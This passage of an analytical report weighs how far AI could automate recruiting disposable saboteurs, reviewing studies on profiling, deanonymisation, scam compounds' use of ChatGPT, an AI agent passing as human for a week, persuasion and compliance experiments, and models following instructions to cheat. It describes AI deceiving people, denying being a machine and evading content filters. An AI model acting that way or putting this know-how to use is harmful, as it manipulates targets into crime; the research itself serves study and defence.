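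Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, found much stronger agreement. They used seven commercial models to score people's personalities from daily video diaries or recordings of them saying whatever was on their minds. The scores matched self-ratings about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks such as ratings by people who know them. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the sample was just over 160 people and that the team did not directly test the models against friends or family.

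Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Wright's participants talked freely, while Zhu's answered set questions. Zhu and colleagues also stripped punctuation and common words from the transcripts before the models read them, and their questionnaire had only two items per trait, so both the transcripts and the trait scores were fairly crude. The study by Wright and colleagues is probably the better guide to what a model can do with rich and honest material, but recruiters don't usually have such material.

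A model may judge personality better by asking its own questions than by only reading what people have written. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 volunteers held 20 short conversations with a chatbot. Its personality scores had correlations with a standard questionnaire ranging from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, compared with 0.29 to 0.33 in an earlier result the paper lists for Facebook posts. Squaring the chatbot's correlations shows that its scores still account for only 14 to 34 percent of the variation between people on the questionnaire. The volunteers were mostly young, educated and at ease with technology.

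Even a perfectly accurate personality score might be a poor predictor of who would commit arson for money. None of these studies tested this, and it would be hard to test without asking people to commit crimes. Personality is also fairly stable, whereas a person's need for money can change within a week. Money was the most important motive among the recruits in ICCT's data, so a candidate's financial circumstances may well matter more than their personality.

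### Candidates who lie

Unlike the volunteers in these studies, some people who answer a recruiter's advert have strong reasons to deceive. A police officer, for example, could prepare a false identity as carefully as OCCRP's reporters prepared "Valeri Ivanov".

None of the profiling studies tested whether a model can pick out an undercover officer or a journalist, and evidence from related fields gives a handler little reason to think it can. *HUMINT* (2026), a preprint on technology in human intelligence work, concludes that nobody has yet adequately shown that machine lie detection, automated emotion recognition and independent judgements of truthfulness work outside the conditions in which researchers developed them. It does identify a useful role for AI in translation and in matching records that refer to the same person.

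Matching records might expose a careless impostor, such as an officer whose photograph also appears on a police website, but it can't rule out a careful one. A new account with few posts could belong to an officer, a teenager who has just joined, or someone who values privacy. Better models may not remove this limit, because the information needed to tell them apart may not be online.

### The arithmetic of rare willingness

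Even a very good screen will flag mostly unwilling people when hardly anyone in the population is willing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handler wants to search 100,000 social media users, of whom 100 would agree to commit sabotage. A model catches 80 percent of the willing and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, which is much better than the personality studies suggest it would do. It would flag 80 willing people and 4,995 others, so only 1.6 percent of the 5,075 people flagged would be willing.

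The general formula is

share of flags that are right = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

where p is the proportion of people who are willing, T is the proportion of willing people the screen catches, and F is the proportion of unwilling people it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, the second term below the line swamps the first unless F is tiny too. The table shows what happens when one number changes at a time.

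| People screened | Willing | Wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 strangers | 100 | 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 strangers | 100 | 0.5% | 80 | about 500 | 14% |
| 1,000 people who answered an advert | 100 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Picking names at random would find a willing person 0.1 percent of the time, and the screen in the first row improves those odds almost sixteenfold. The handler would still approach about 62 unwilling people for every willing one, and any of them might report the approach. Cutting false flags tenfold, as in the second row, helps a good deal but still leaves most of the flags wrong.

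In the third row, the handler uses the original screen on people who have already replied to an advert. Nearly two thirds of the flags are now right because the advert raised the proportion of willing people before the screening began. A crude advert followed by a mediocre screen can therefore beat a sophisticated search of the general public.

However, that row understates the handler's risk because it assumes that the screen is equally unlikely to flag each of the 900 people who would refuse. Police officers and journalists who answer such adverts are trying to look willing, so if ten of the 900 were undercover, the screen might flag nearly all ten.

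The same arithmetic applies to deanonymisation. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one in 10,000 anonymous users had a match in a database, their method could find at least 9 percent of the users who did have a match, with 90 percent of its answers correct. To achieve that, it could wrongly name only about one in a million users without a match. The test included 5,000 such users, far too few to measure an error rate that low, so the estimate is very uncertain.

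Identity is also easier to screen for than willingness. Whether two accounts belong to the same person has a definite answer, and details such as an employer or a home town can help to establish it. A system can give no answer when those details are missing. Willingness to commit a crime leaves no comparable evidence, and many people may not know whether they are willing until someone asks them.

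### How far software can take each stage

Spotting through adverts can already run at the autonomous level once a person has decided what kind of job to offer. Compiling a profile of a named person can also run at that level. Heiding and colleagues' tool did this alone in 2024, and when a person checked its research, it needed correcting in only 8 percent of cases. The evidence supports the supervised level for picking out particular strangers and deciding whom to contact. A model can search for and rank candidates, but it sometimes describes the wrong person, and the tests have mostly involved people who were easy to find.

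Assessment is further behind than spotting. A model can check a candidate's story against public records under supervision. It remains at the assisted level for judging whether candidates would act and whether they are who they claim to be. At that level, a model can summarise what it has found, but a person has no good reason to trust its verdict.

A handler could still let software decide. A model could run an assessment as brief as the one "Privet Bot" used. A candidate's response to a small task is probably better evidence of willingness than any personality score.

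## Development of trust through conversation

Development, the stage that turns a contact into a relationship, can take months of friendly meetings before an officer asks for anything that matters.

Handlers of disposable recruits often skip building trust, as the "Privet Bot" recruiter did. Someone who sets a fire for cash needs to believe they will be paid, but doesn't need to like the handler. Recruiters who approach their own friends can skip this stage too. It is hard to avoid when a stranger has to make somebody believe a false story, as the telephone fraudsters in Russia had to, or when a state wants one particular person who has never answered an advert. These approaches take so much labour that an intelligence service has to choose its targets carefully. If software could hold the conversations, the service could be less selective.

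### Whether software can build trust

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank on technology and national security, makes the fullest case for automating this stage in *The Digital Case Officer*, published in September 2025. The paper gives AI a role in every stage of the recruitment cycle. For development, it envisages software that runs an invented persona, remembers every earlier exchange and keeps hundreds of conversations going at once. But SCSP also argues that building the trust a person needs to betray their country is something "an algorithm cannot perform".

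Both claims can be true if a human takes over from the software partway through the recruitment. In a fictional scene set in 2028, software identifies a disaffected researcher in a foreign ministry and chats with him for a week on a technical message board. When he agrees to keep talking and suggests a secure way to do it, a human officer takes over and arranges to meet him. Passing secrets could get the man killed, a far greater risk than chatting with a stranger about research policy, so it plausibly requires a deeper kind of trust.

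But SCSP doesn't apply this division consistently. Elsewhere it describes software that makes small talk for months until it has gained a target's trust, and that the target may come to see as an unusually understanding friend. That sounds very like the bond it says an algorithm can't create. SCSP drew on expert workshops and public sources, and has no experiment to support either claim. Its view of the limits of software relies partly on a remark by Richard Moore, the former head of MI6, that the bond between a spy and an officer is "uniquely stubbornly human".

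Another reason SCSP wants a person involved is that somebody should be accountable if a source dies. This is a good reason for a democratic intelligence service to keep officers in charge, but it isn't evidence about what software can do. A state that abandons its recruits when the police catch them may not worry about accountability. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Human Intelligence Operations*, a thesis by a Hungarian officer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, also concludes that AI is better suited to multiplying the work of officers than to replacing them.

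*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal by a former CIA case officer now at the research organisation RAND, accepts that AI already rivals people at persuasion in narrow settings and suggests that officers use it to prepare for meetings. Mulligan also expects AI to make digital contact less valuable. As convincing fakes spread, it becomes rational for targets to trust anything on a screen less. They also have reason to be wary of skilful persuasion, because if a message may have been tuned to their personality, finding it convincing is weaker evidence that it is true. He therefore expects meetings in person to become more valuable, and told Defense One, in *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work*, that human intelligence will keep an essential human element for the foreseeable future.

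Mulligan describes how people ought to respond, but they may not respond that way. Some evidence of what they do comes from a crisis helpline in India that human counsellors run over WhatsApp. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 75,777 conversations from the helpline for clients who suspected they were talking to a machine. The share rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025. Distrust was growing, as Mulligan would predict, but from a very low level. These figures count only people who voiced their doubts.

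The suspicions were also easy to calm. When counsellors reassured clients, 55 percent became less suspicious and another 28 percent moved on. The counsellors were telling the truth, as far as the helpline knows, but clients had little way of checking this. Common triggers were unanswered questions, repetitive replies and slow responses, which are as typical of a busy person as of a machine. Some clients may have been reacting to the helpline's automated opening messages.

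### Arguments about knowing spies

Both publications concern people who know they are spying. Mulligan explicitly leaves out covert action, which would include sabotage, though he calls AI's implications for it profound. Both publications' arguments therefore need some adjustment before they apply to an unwitting recruit.

The argument about betrayal mostly does not apply to unwitting recruits, because they only have to find a story plausible, which requires much less trust than trusting a stranger with their lives.

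The argument about scale is stronger for disposable recruits than for spies. In SCSP's scene, every promising contact ends up with an officer, so the number of officers limits how many spies the service can run, however many conversations the software holds. A handler of disposable recruits doesn't intend to meet them, so has no such limit at this stage.

SCSP also warns that a source who discovers they have risked their life for a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating. This matters less if the recruit is needed for only one job and finds out afterwards. Discovery before the job could do more damage than it would with a knowing spy, because an unwitting recruit who learns that the "friend" is a machine has reason to doubt everything else they were told. The spy would still know which country was using the software.

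Distrust of digital contact is a more serious problem for the handler. A case officer can respond by meeting the source in person, as Mulligan recommends. To do that, a handler in another country would have to either give up the safety of working remotely or send an intermediary.

### What scam workers do

Criminals already build false relationships by text on a large scale. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends a stranger online over weeks or months and then steers them towards a fake investment. Much of the work takes place in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations and five victims of the scams. Most of the workers were low-level scammers whom traffickers had forced or tricked into the job.

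Scam work is divided much as in SCSP's scene. Low-level workers follow detailed playbooks to make contact and build trust, and then senior staff take over to extract the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on making contact or building trust. Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87 percent of scam labour is well suited to automation, but the figure comes from that single division.

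All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat so far, which is the assisted level. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to keep up several conversations at once, which is closer to supervised automation. None reported a compound that had fully automated trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than access to a model. That obstacle weakens as models get cheaper, and it would not apply in the same way to an intelligence service that has to pay its staff.

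The compounds use people rather than AI for the final step, which the insiders thought too valuable to risk because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. This reason differs from SCSP's. The final step also involves running the fake investment platform and laundering the proceeds.

### A week with a person and a machine

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust without human help. They asked volunteers, mainly from a university community, to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a person with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent built on two models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software to manage its memory and the timing of its messages. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. The volunteers thought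 both partners were human. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

At the end, participants filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. The model scored higher overall, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if participants trusted both equally. The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The gaps on reliability and on a scale designed for trust in online settings were small enough to be due to chance.

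Each partner also asked the participant to install a harmless app on the last day. Ten of the 22 participants (46 percent) installed the app the model suggested, and four (18 percent) installed the one the human suggested. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time. If none of them did, the figure is about 18 percent, which is weak evidence. The human suggested a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, so some participants may just have wanted the productivity tool more.

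The model may have outperformed the human partners through effort as much as skill. Participants sent it between 70 and 80 percent of all their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. The human partners chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, and the researchers acknowledge that these partners lacked the experience and desperation of real scam workers. The experiment shows that a tireless model can compete with a briefly trained person, but not that it would beat an accomplished con artist or a good case officer. Many handlers, however, may be no more skilled than these human partners.

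Its most important result is that a model kept up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to expect a machine. This result doesn't depend on the comparison with the human. When the model forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted an ordinary excuse. A week of friendly text chat is therefore feasible at the autonomous level, even with models that are now well out of date.

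However, the participants had agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying after the first message, and many do. The researchers attributed the ten dropouts to the time involved or a lack of interest. A real handler would have lost these people too. The study also does not show whether trust would survive months of contact, or a request that carries any risk.

Monitoring may not catch this stage, because the messages are innocuous. Gressel and colleagues ran three content filters on 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues covering only the first contact and the trust-building. One filter had flagged nearly all of a set of fake tax scams, but none of the three correctly identified any of the romance-baiting dialogues, and their few alarms were about harmless remarks. A filter designed to detect talk of arson would have the same difficulty with a handler who hasn't mentioned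 it yet.

### Closeness in larger experiments

The advantage for machines is smaller in larger experiments. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students exchanged answers to a series of questions with a supposed partner for about 15 minutes. When the questions were personal and the students thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people, with average ratings of 4.48 and 3.85 on a nine-point scale. Small talk produced no significant difference. The AI's answers revealed more about its invented characters, and participants tended to feel closer to partners who revealed more.

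The AI and the human partners had both written their answers before the experiment, so the students felt closer to their partners even though nothing they read was a response to what they had said. People evidently produce part of the closeness in such an exchange themselves, so a model doesn't need much insight into someone to make them feel closer.

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed AI agents in small online teams without telling the 786 human participants which teammates were machines. On average, participants trusted supportive agents about as much as human teammates (5.57 and 5.47 on a seven-point scale) and trusted agents that argued less (4.87). The tasks were brief and the teammates were strangers, which may explain why the large gap found in the week-long study doesn't appear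 here.

### Attachment to a known machine

People also grow attached to AI companions they know are machines. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. The participants then talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer and more personal for some participants and colder for others.

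Users of the warmer versions relied on the model slightly more and were sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on a 100-point scale. Yet they enjoyed it less over time. The warm versions began 11 points ahead of the cold ones for engagement and finished four points ahead. Moderate warmth worked better than extreme warmth. Access to earlier chats made no difference to how appealing people found the model, which casts some doubt on the importance SCSP attaches to perfect recall.

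Psychologists use "attachment" to mean a bond with someone a person turns to for comfort and whose absence causes distress. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the evidence for such bonds among users of AI companions as scattered. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either with the companion app Replika or on word games. After three weeks, the app had made no significant overall difference to its users' social health or relationships. A companion would not by itself cut most users off from friends who might talk them out of a recruiter's request.

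A handler talking to hundreds of people needs only a few of them to respond strongly, and average results can obscure those few. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, participants who most wanted company saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who initially trusted the chatbot more, and felt more drawn to it, became more dependent.

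None of these trials asked people to do anything risky for the companion, and sadness when a chat ends does not show willingness to commit a crime. The trials do show that a handler would not always have to hide that the companion is an AI. Kleinert and colleagues found that students who believed their partner was an AI still came to feel closer to it, though less so than students who believed it was human. In 2023, Scientific American's *Chatbot Honeypot* warned that people with security clearances might confide in a companion app without knowing who ran it.

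### Whether people notice the machine

Most research on this question uses some version of the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and must say which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gave judges five minutes, and the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Without such instructions, the figure was 36 percent, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Bergen suggested at the time that models could appear human but were worse at working out what that required.

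In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own instructions. They then tested it in Finnish, which they expected to be harder because models are trained on less of it. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 47 percent identified the human correctly, 44 percent chose the machine, and the rest were undecided. Judges who relied on language did worst, often because they took slang as a sign of a real Finn. With so few judges, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell the human from the machine.

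Those judges knew that one partner was a machine, but a recruit would have no such warning. The participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment are a better comparison, because they judged their teammates only after they had finished working together. They correctly identified 32 percent of the AI agents but also mistook 28 percent of the humans for AI, which is no better than guessing. Participants who knew more about AI did no better than the others.

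When Gressel and colleagues told their participants that one of their two partners had been a machine, 20 of 22 named the right one, which seems to contradict the findings above. The researchers attributed this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew something all along. But hindsight bias makes people overconfident about an answer they have already heard, and these participants had to supply the answer themselves. They had probably noticed real clues during the week and explained them away. One had asked her partner whether he was using AI, and believed his denial. A warning might therefore protect people in long conversations more than the short tests suggest.

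Software is better than people at telling machines from humans. Yan and colleagues could separate the two very accurately by analysing their messages, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that the detection tool GPTZero was right about 86 to 89 percent of the time, more often than human judges. But somebody has to run the tool, and machines are probably rare in ordinary private chats. If one conversation in 100 involved a hidden machine, a detector that was right 88 percent of the time would raise more than 13 false alarms for each machine it caught.

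Shared experience can also help people detect an AI impostor. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a game in which schoolchildren tried to find AI doubles of their classmates in a group chat. Some began by accusing anyone who spelled correctly. They did better once they noticed that the doubles kept announcing hobbies that the whole class already knew about. A recruit who has met a handler only online has no shared offline experience to check the handler's messages against.

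## The request to act, and why people agree

Even after a handler has found a candidate, assessed them and won their trust, that person is not a recruit until they agree to act. Mulligan writes that a case officer must persuade people to meet, to become a source, and to keep supplying secrets. Only becoming a source counts as recruitment in the narrow sense. For a disposable recruit, that step may be a few messages about the job and the pay.

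Persuasion changes what someone believes, whereas compliance is doing what somebody asked, and either can happen without the other. A man might photograph a railway bridge for cash without changing his views on the war. An hour with a chatbot might turn a woman against military aid, but she may never act on her new opinion. Sabotage requires compliance, but researchers studying AI have mostly measured persuasion.

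### How far models change minds

Early comparisons between models and human persuaders had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers studies in which models did as well as people or better, and others in which they did worse. Context explained much of the difference. The largest experiments have produced more consistent results.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word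 message that a model had written.

Those participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), both sides had money at stake. In the first experiment, 1,242 people either took a ten-question quiz and were paid for correct answers, or tried to steer a quiz taker towards a particular answer and were paid for succeeding. Some quiz takers chatted with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

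People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the answers right. When a human persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62 percent, and when Claude did, it fell to 55 percent. Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as the paid human persuaders did, even though mistakes cost the quiz takers money. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better at deceiving people than the human persuaders from the first experiment, but not significantly better overall.

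Paid amateurs may be a weak comparison, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They later returned for a second round, after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

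| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 |

The row for the slowed-down AI matters most for covert recruitment. Without limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters. Participants also rated the slower version as more human. A model posing as a person would probably have to write like one, and would then lose most of its edge over a skilled persuader. It would still be as persuasive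 as a coached champion, and its operator could run as many conversations as they could pay for.

### What makes the models persuasive

AI appears to persuade people mainly through the amount of information it gives them in conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model told to use facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive. Strategies from psychology, such as appeals to the listener's moral values, worked less well. In the contest with the debaters, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved.

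Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants could barely tell whether their partner had made things up. A handler would therefore lose little by lying within a single conversation.

Personalisation matters less than people often assume. Mulligan recommends that case officers use AI to tailor their approach to a source's beliefs and personality. But in the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, and never by more than one point. The information covered people's opinions, their reasons for holding them, and details such as age and political party. It didn't include debts or recent job losses, which a recruiter might find far more useful. Personal data may help a handler more in choosing whom to approach than in deciding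 what to say.

Training also has a sizeable effect. Tuning a small open-weight model for persuasion raised its effect from about six points to nine, level with a far larger 2024 version of GPT-4o. Such a model can run on a laptop. Making a model larger helped less, adding about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it.

The effects fade gradually. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the shift remained after a month. In a follow-up to the debating experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This decay would be a much smaller problem for someone who needs a recruit to act within days than for a political campaign or a case officer with a long-term source.

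### From opinions to sabotage, step by step

These results are often the basis for a much bigger claim, that models could talk people into sabotage. That conclusion needs several further premises:

1. A conversation with a model changes what people think.
2. The change lasts until it is time to act.
3. People whose opinions change go on to act accordingly.
4. What works for cheap and lawful acts also works for dangerous and criminal ones.
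5. People will do this at the request of a machine, or won't realise that it is one.

The experiments so far show that conversations change opinions, and that the change lasts long enough to cover a job done within the next few days. The link from opinion to action is much weaker.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested that link on 14,779 British adults. A model tried to persuade each of them to sign a real petition, on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. Only those who went to a separate page and submitted their name and email address counted as having signed. The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

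But the versions of the AI that changed the most minds didn't collect the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could still be around 0.5. The second experiment gives stronger evidence that the two effects differ. Of the eight strategies, instructing a model to supply facts about the issue changed opinions the most and increased signing the least, although it still raised signing by 16 points.

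Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A model may therefore be better at getting sympathisers to act than at turning indifferent people into activists. Among Russia's recruits in Europe, that would apply to the minority who believe in the cause, nearly all of whom also wanted payment.

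So premise 3 is doubtful as it stands, but a handler doesn't strictly need it, because models can apparently get people to act without changing their opinions much. The handler does need this to hold when the act is risky or demanding.

### Costly acts and dishonest ones

Donating is a bigger commitment than signing because it costs money. In the last of the debating experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by seven, compared with an unrelated chat. When the researchers offered another bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation detectably affected what people gave.

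It may be harder to persuade people to make an effort than to give a little money. In the first petition experiment, people could also earn money for the campaign by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to a persuasive model made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant without one of the eight petitions. The most tedious task had the weakest result, although clicks can't be compared directly with signatures.

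None of these acts was wrong, and participants may have been pleased to do them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), shows how people respond when somebody asks them to cheat. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting die rolls, where higher numbers meant more money. Another 975 people then received the instructions and earned a bonus for following them. A second experiment used the same design for declaring taxable income, with the tax going to the Red Cross.

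Across the two experiments, people carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. That is encouraging, considering how little harm was involved. But a quarter or more of the people who received a stranger's written request to cheat complied for a trivial sum, and a handler needs only a handful of people. These percentages can't be applied to arson, though, because it is so much worse than misreporting a die roll.

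A small average effect might still matter when very few people would agree to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that willingness to commit arson follows a bell curve and that one person in 1,000 is willing enough to say yes. In the second petition experiment, the AI raised support for the petitions by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. If a conversation raised everyone's willingness to commit arson by the same amount, the number who would say yes would rise from 1 to about 1.6 in 1,000. This assumption is generous, because it treats arson as being as open to argument as child poverty and assumes that the people most willing to commit it respond like everyone else.

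Köbis and colleagues also gave the instructions to four AI models, all now dated, in place of people. The models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent of the instructions that called for full cheating. Compliance fell considerably when the request explicitly forbade cheating, but a handler would have no reason to forbid it. Replacing a human intermediary with software could therefore remove someone who might have refused to pass on an order.

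Delegating to a machine may also make the order easier to give. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95 percent were honest. When they instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit, about 15 percent chose full accuracy. The dial let them profit from cheating without explicitly telling the machine to cheat. An intelligence officer who has already decided to burn down a warehouse probably doesn't need that excuse, but a volunteer or a small-time criminal running recruits for a fee might.

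### Obeying a person and obeying a machine

Some people do harm because an authority tells them to, without much argument or reward. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The psychologist Jerry Burger later ran a version with more safeguards. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, 70 percent of his participants continued past the 150-volt point, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's equivalent condition, and the difference could be due to chance. Seeing someone else refuse did not make participants more likely to refuse.

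Polish psychologists have tried the same kind of experiment with a robot giving the orders. Science in Poland reports very high obedience to both the robot and a human professor, though with only 20 people in each group. In another study, at SWPS University, 63 percent of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75 percent obeyed a person. Those under the robot also worked more slowly and less effectively.

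A recruiter on a messaging app has little of what gave Milgram's experimenter authority. Milgram's participants were in a laboratory, face to face with someone who seemed to be a scientist and who took responsibility for the outcome. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone in one variation, obedience fell sharply. The fraudsters who posed as FSB officers did use phone calls to get people to commit arson, but they had to keep up the pressure for days. Milgram's results are more relevant to those calls than to a stranger offering someone cash to start a fire.

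People also seem less inclined to follow orders when they know the orders come from an AI. In one experiment, 320 online workers recommended a bonus for a partner. A supervisor, supposedly either a human or an AI, then told them to make it very low because the partner was a single parent with a small child. On average, participants moved 40 percent of the way from their own figure towards the human supervisor's, and 29 percent of the way towards the AI's. They believed the partner would really lose the money. In a related experiment, describing the AI as able to feel emotions and giving it a human-sounding voice made no difference.

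This may reflect general indifference to a machine's opinion more than moral resistance. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) found that people also follow advice to behave morally less when it comes from an AI, apparently because they worry less about how it will judge them. In this study, a more human-like AI did get more compliance.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that arguments, by contrast, are no less persuasive when labelled as AI-written. This is plausible, because an argument can be convincing whoever makes it, whereas people's willingness to follow an order depends on who gives it. An AI handler would thus have more reason to pose as a human when giving instructions than when discussing politics. The tests in which people failed to spot a machine suggest that it could often do so undetected, at least by text.

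### Money as the simpler explanation

Eloquence may have little to do with why disposable recruits agree. ICCT and GLOBSEC found that money was the most important motive, and DW reports that payments in their earlier study started at a few euros for graffiti. The "Privet Bot" recruiter began with the jobs and the prices. If a curt offer is enough, the handler doesn't need a model that can beat a champion debater.

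The data on perpetrators include only people who agreed. They show that money was enough for many of those recruits, but not how many others turned down the same offer, or whether a better conversation would have changed their minds. The motives defendants give after arrest are also unreliable.

Even so, money explains the known cases better than persuasion does. Persuasion would be most useful to a handler who had many hesitant candidates and couldn't afford to pay them more. A state can easily afford to, because the sums are tiny by the standards of an intelligence budget, and offering more money is simpler than improving the conversation. Money also attracts people who have already decided that they might break the law, so they may need little persuading.

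On this account, AI could still help with recruitment without any special persuasive ability. Software could answer every reply to an advert at any hour, in the candidate's own language, and make each candidate the same offer. It could do this at the autonomous level once a person had set the task and the price. Candidates would still have to believe that they would be paid. A fluent and attentive correspondent might seem more reliable than a curt one, but a small payment in advance would probably be more convincing.

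Money works less well on people who aren't looking for it. An employee with access to a particular site may be comfortably off, and people motivated by ideology want a cause as well as a fee. A model's skill in conversation could help recruit such people, but they don't make up most of Russia's known recruits in Europe. None of the persuasion experiments varied both the payment and the quality of the conversation, so how much each matters is still a guess.

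### When the task looks innocent

When a recruiter hides the nature of a task, as with the parcel that Vasilijus Kovačas says he carried as a favour, the recruit does not have to knowingly accept a danger or break a law, which is the weakest step between changing opinions and sabotage. The recruit only has to agree to something that looks like a favour, a small job or a good cause. The evidence that models can get people to act is strongest for harmless-looking requests like these, because they are much closer to the ones researchers have tested, such as signing a petition, giving away part of a bonus or, in the week-long trust study, installing an app.

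Such requests also need a different skill from debating. Long, fact-filled arguments win debates, but a 300-word case for delivering a parcel may make the recipient suspicious of its contents. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people resist arguments they recognise as persuasive tactics. For an innocent-looking task, a brief, ordinary reason is usually enough, and most people can think of one without a model's help.

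A model that deceives people becomes less persuasive with each further request. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly one point with every question. The decline came mainly from the questions on which it argued for a wrong answer. After participants had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its suggestions 60 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent otherwise. Human persuaders showed no such decline. A model would probably have the same problem if it kept making increasingly strange requests of an unwitting recruit, but it might not if it asked for only one small favour.

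A handler also cannot make every task look innocent. People may carry a package without knowing what it contains, but someone pouring petrol over a warehouse door would almost certainly know what they were doing. In the 2024 parcel plot, somebody had to prepare the incendiary devices. Hiding the purpose means fewer people have to agree to a crime, but often some still do.

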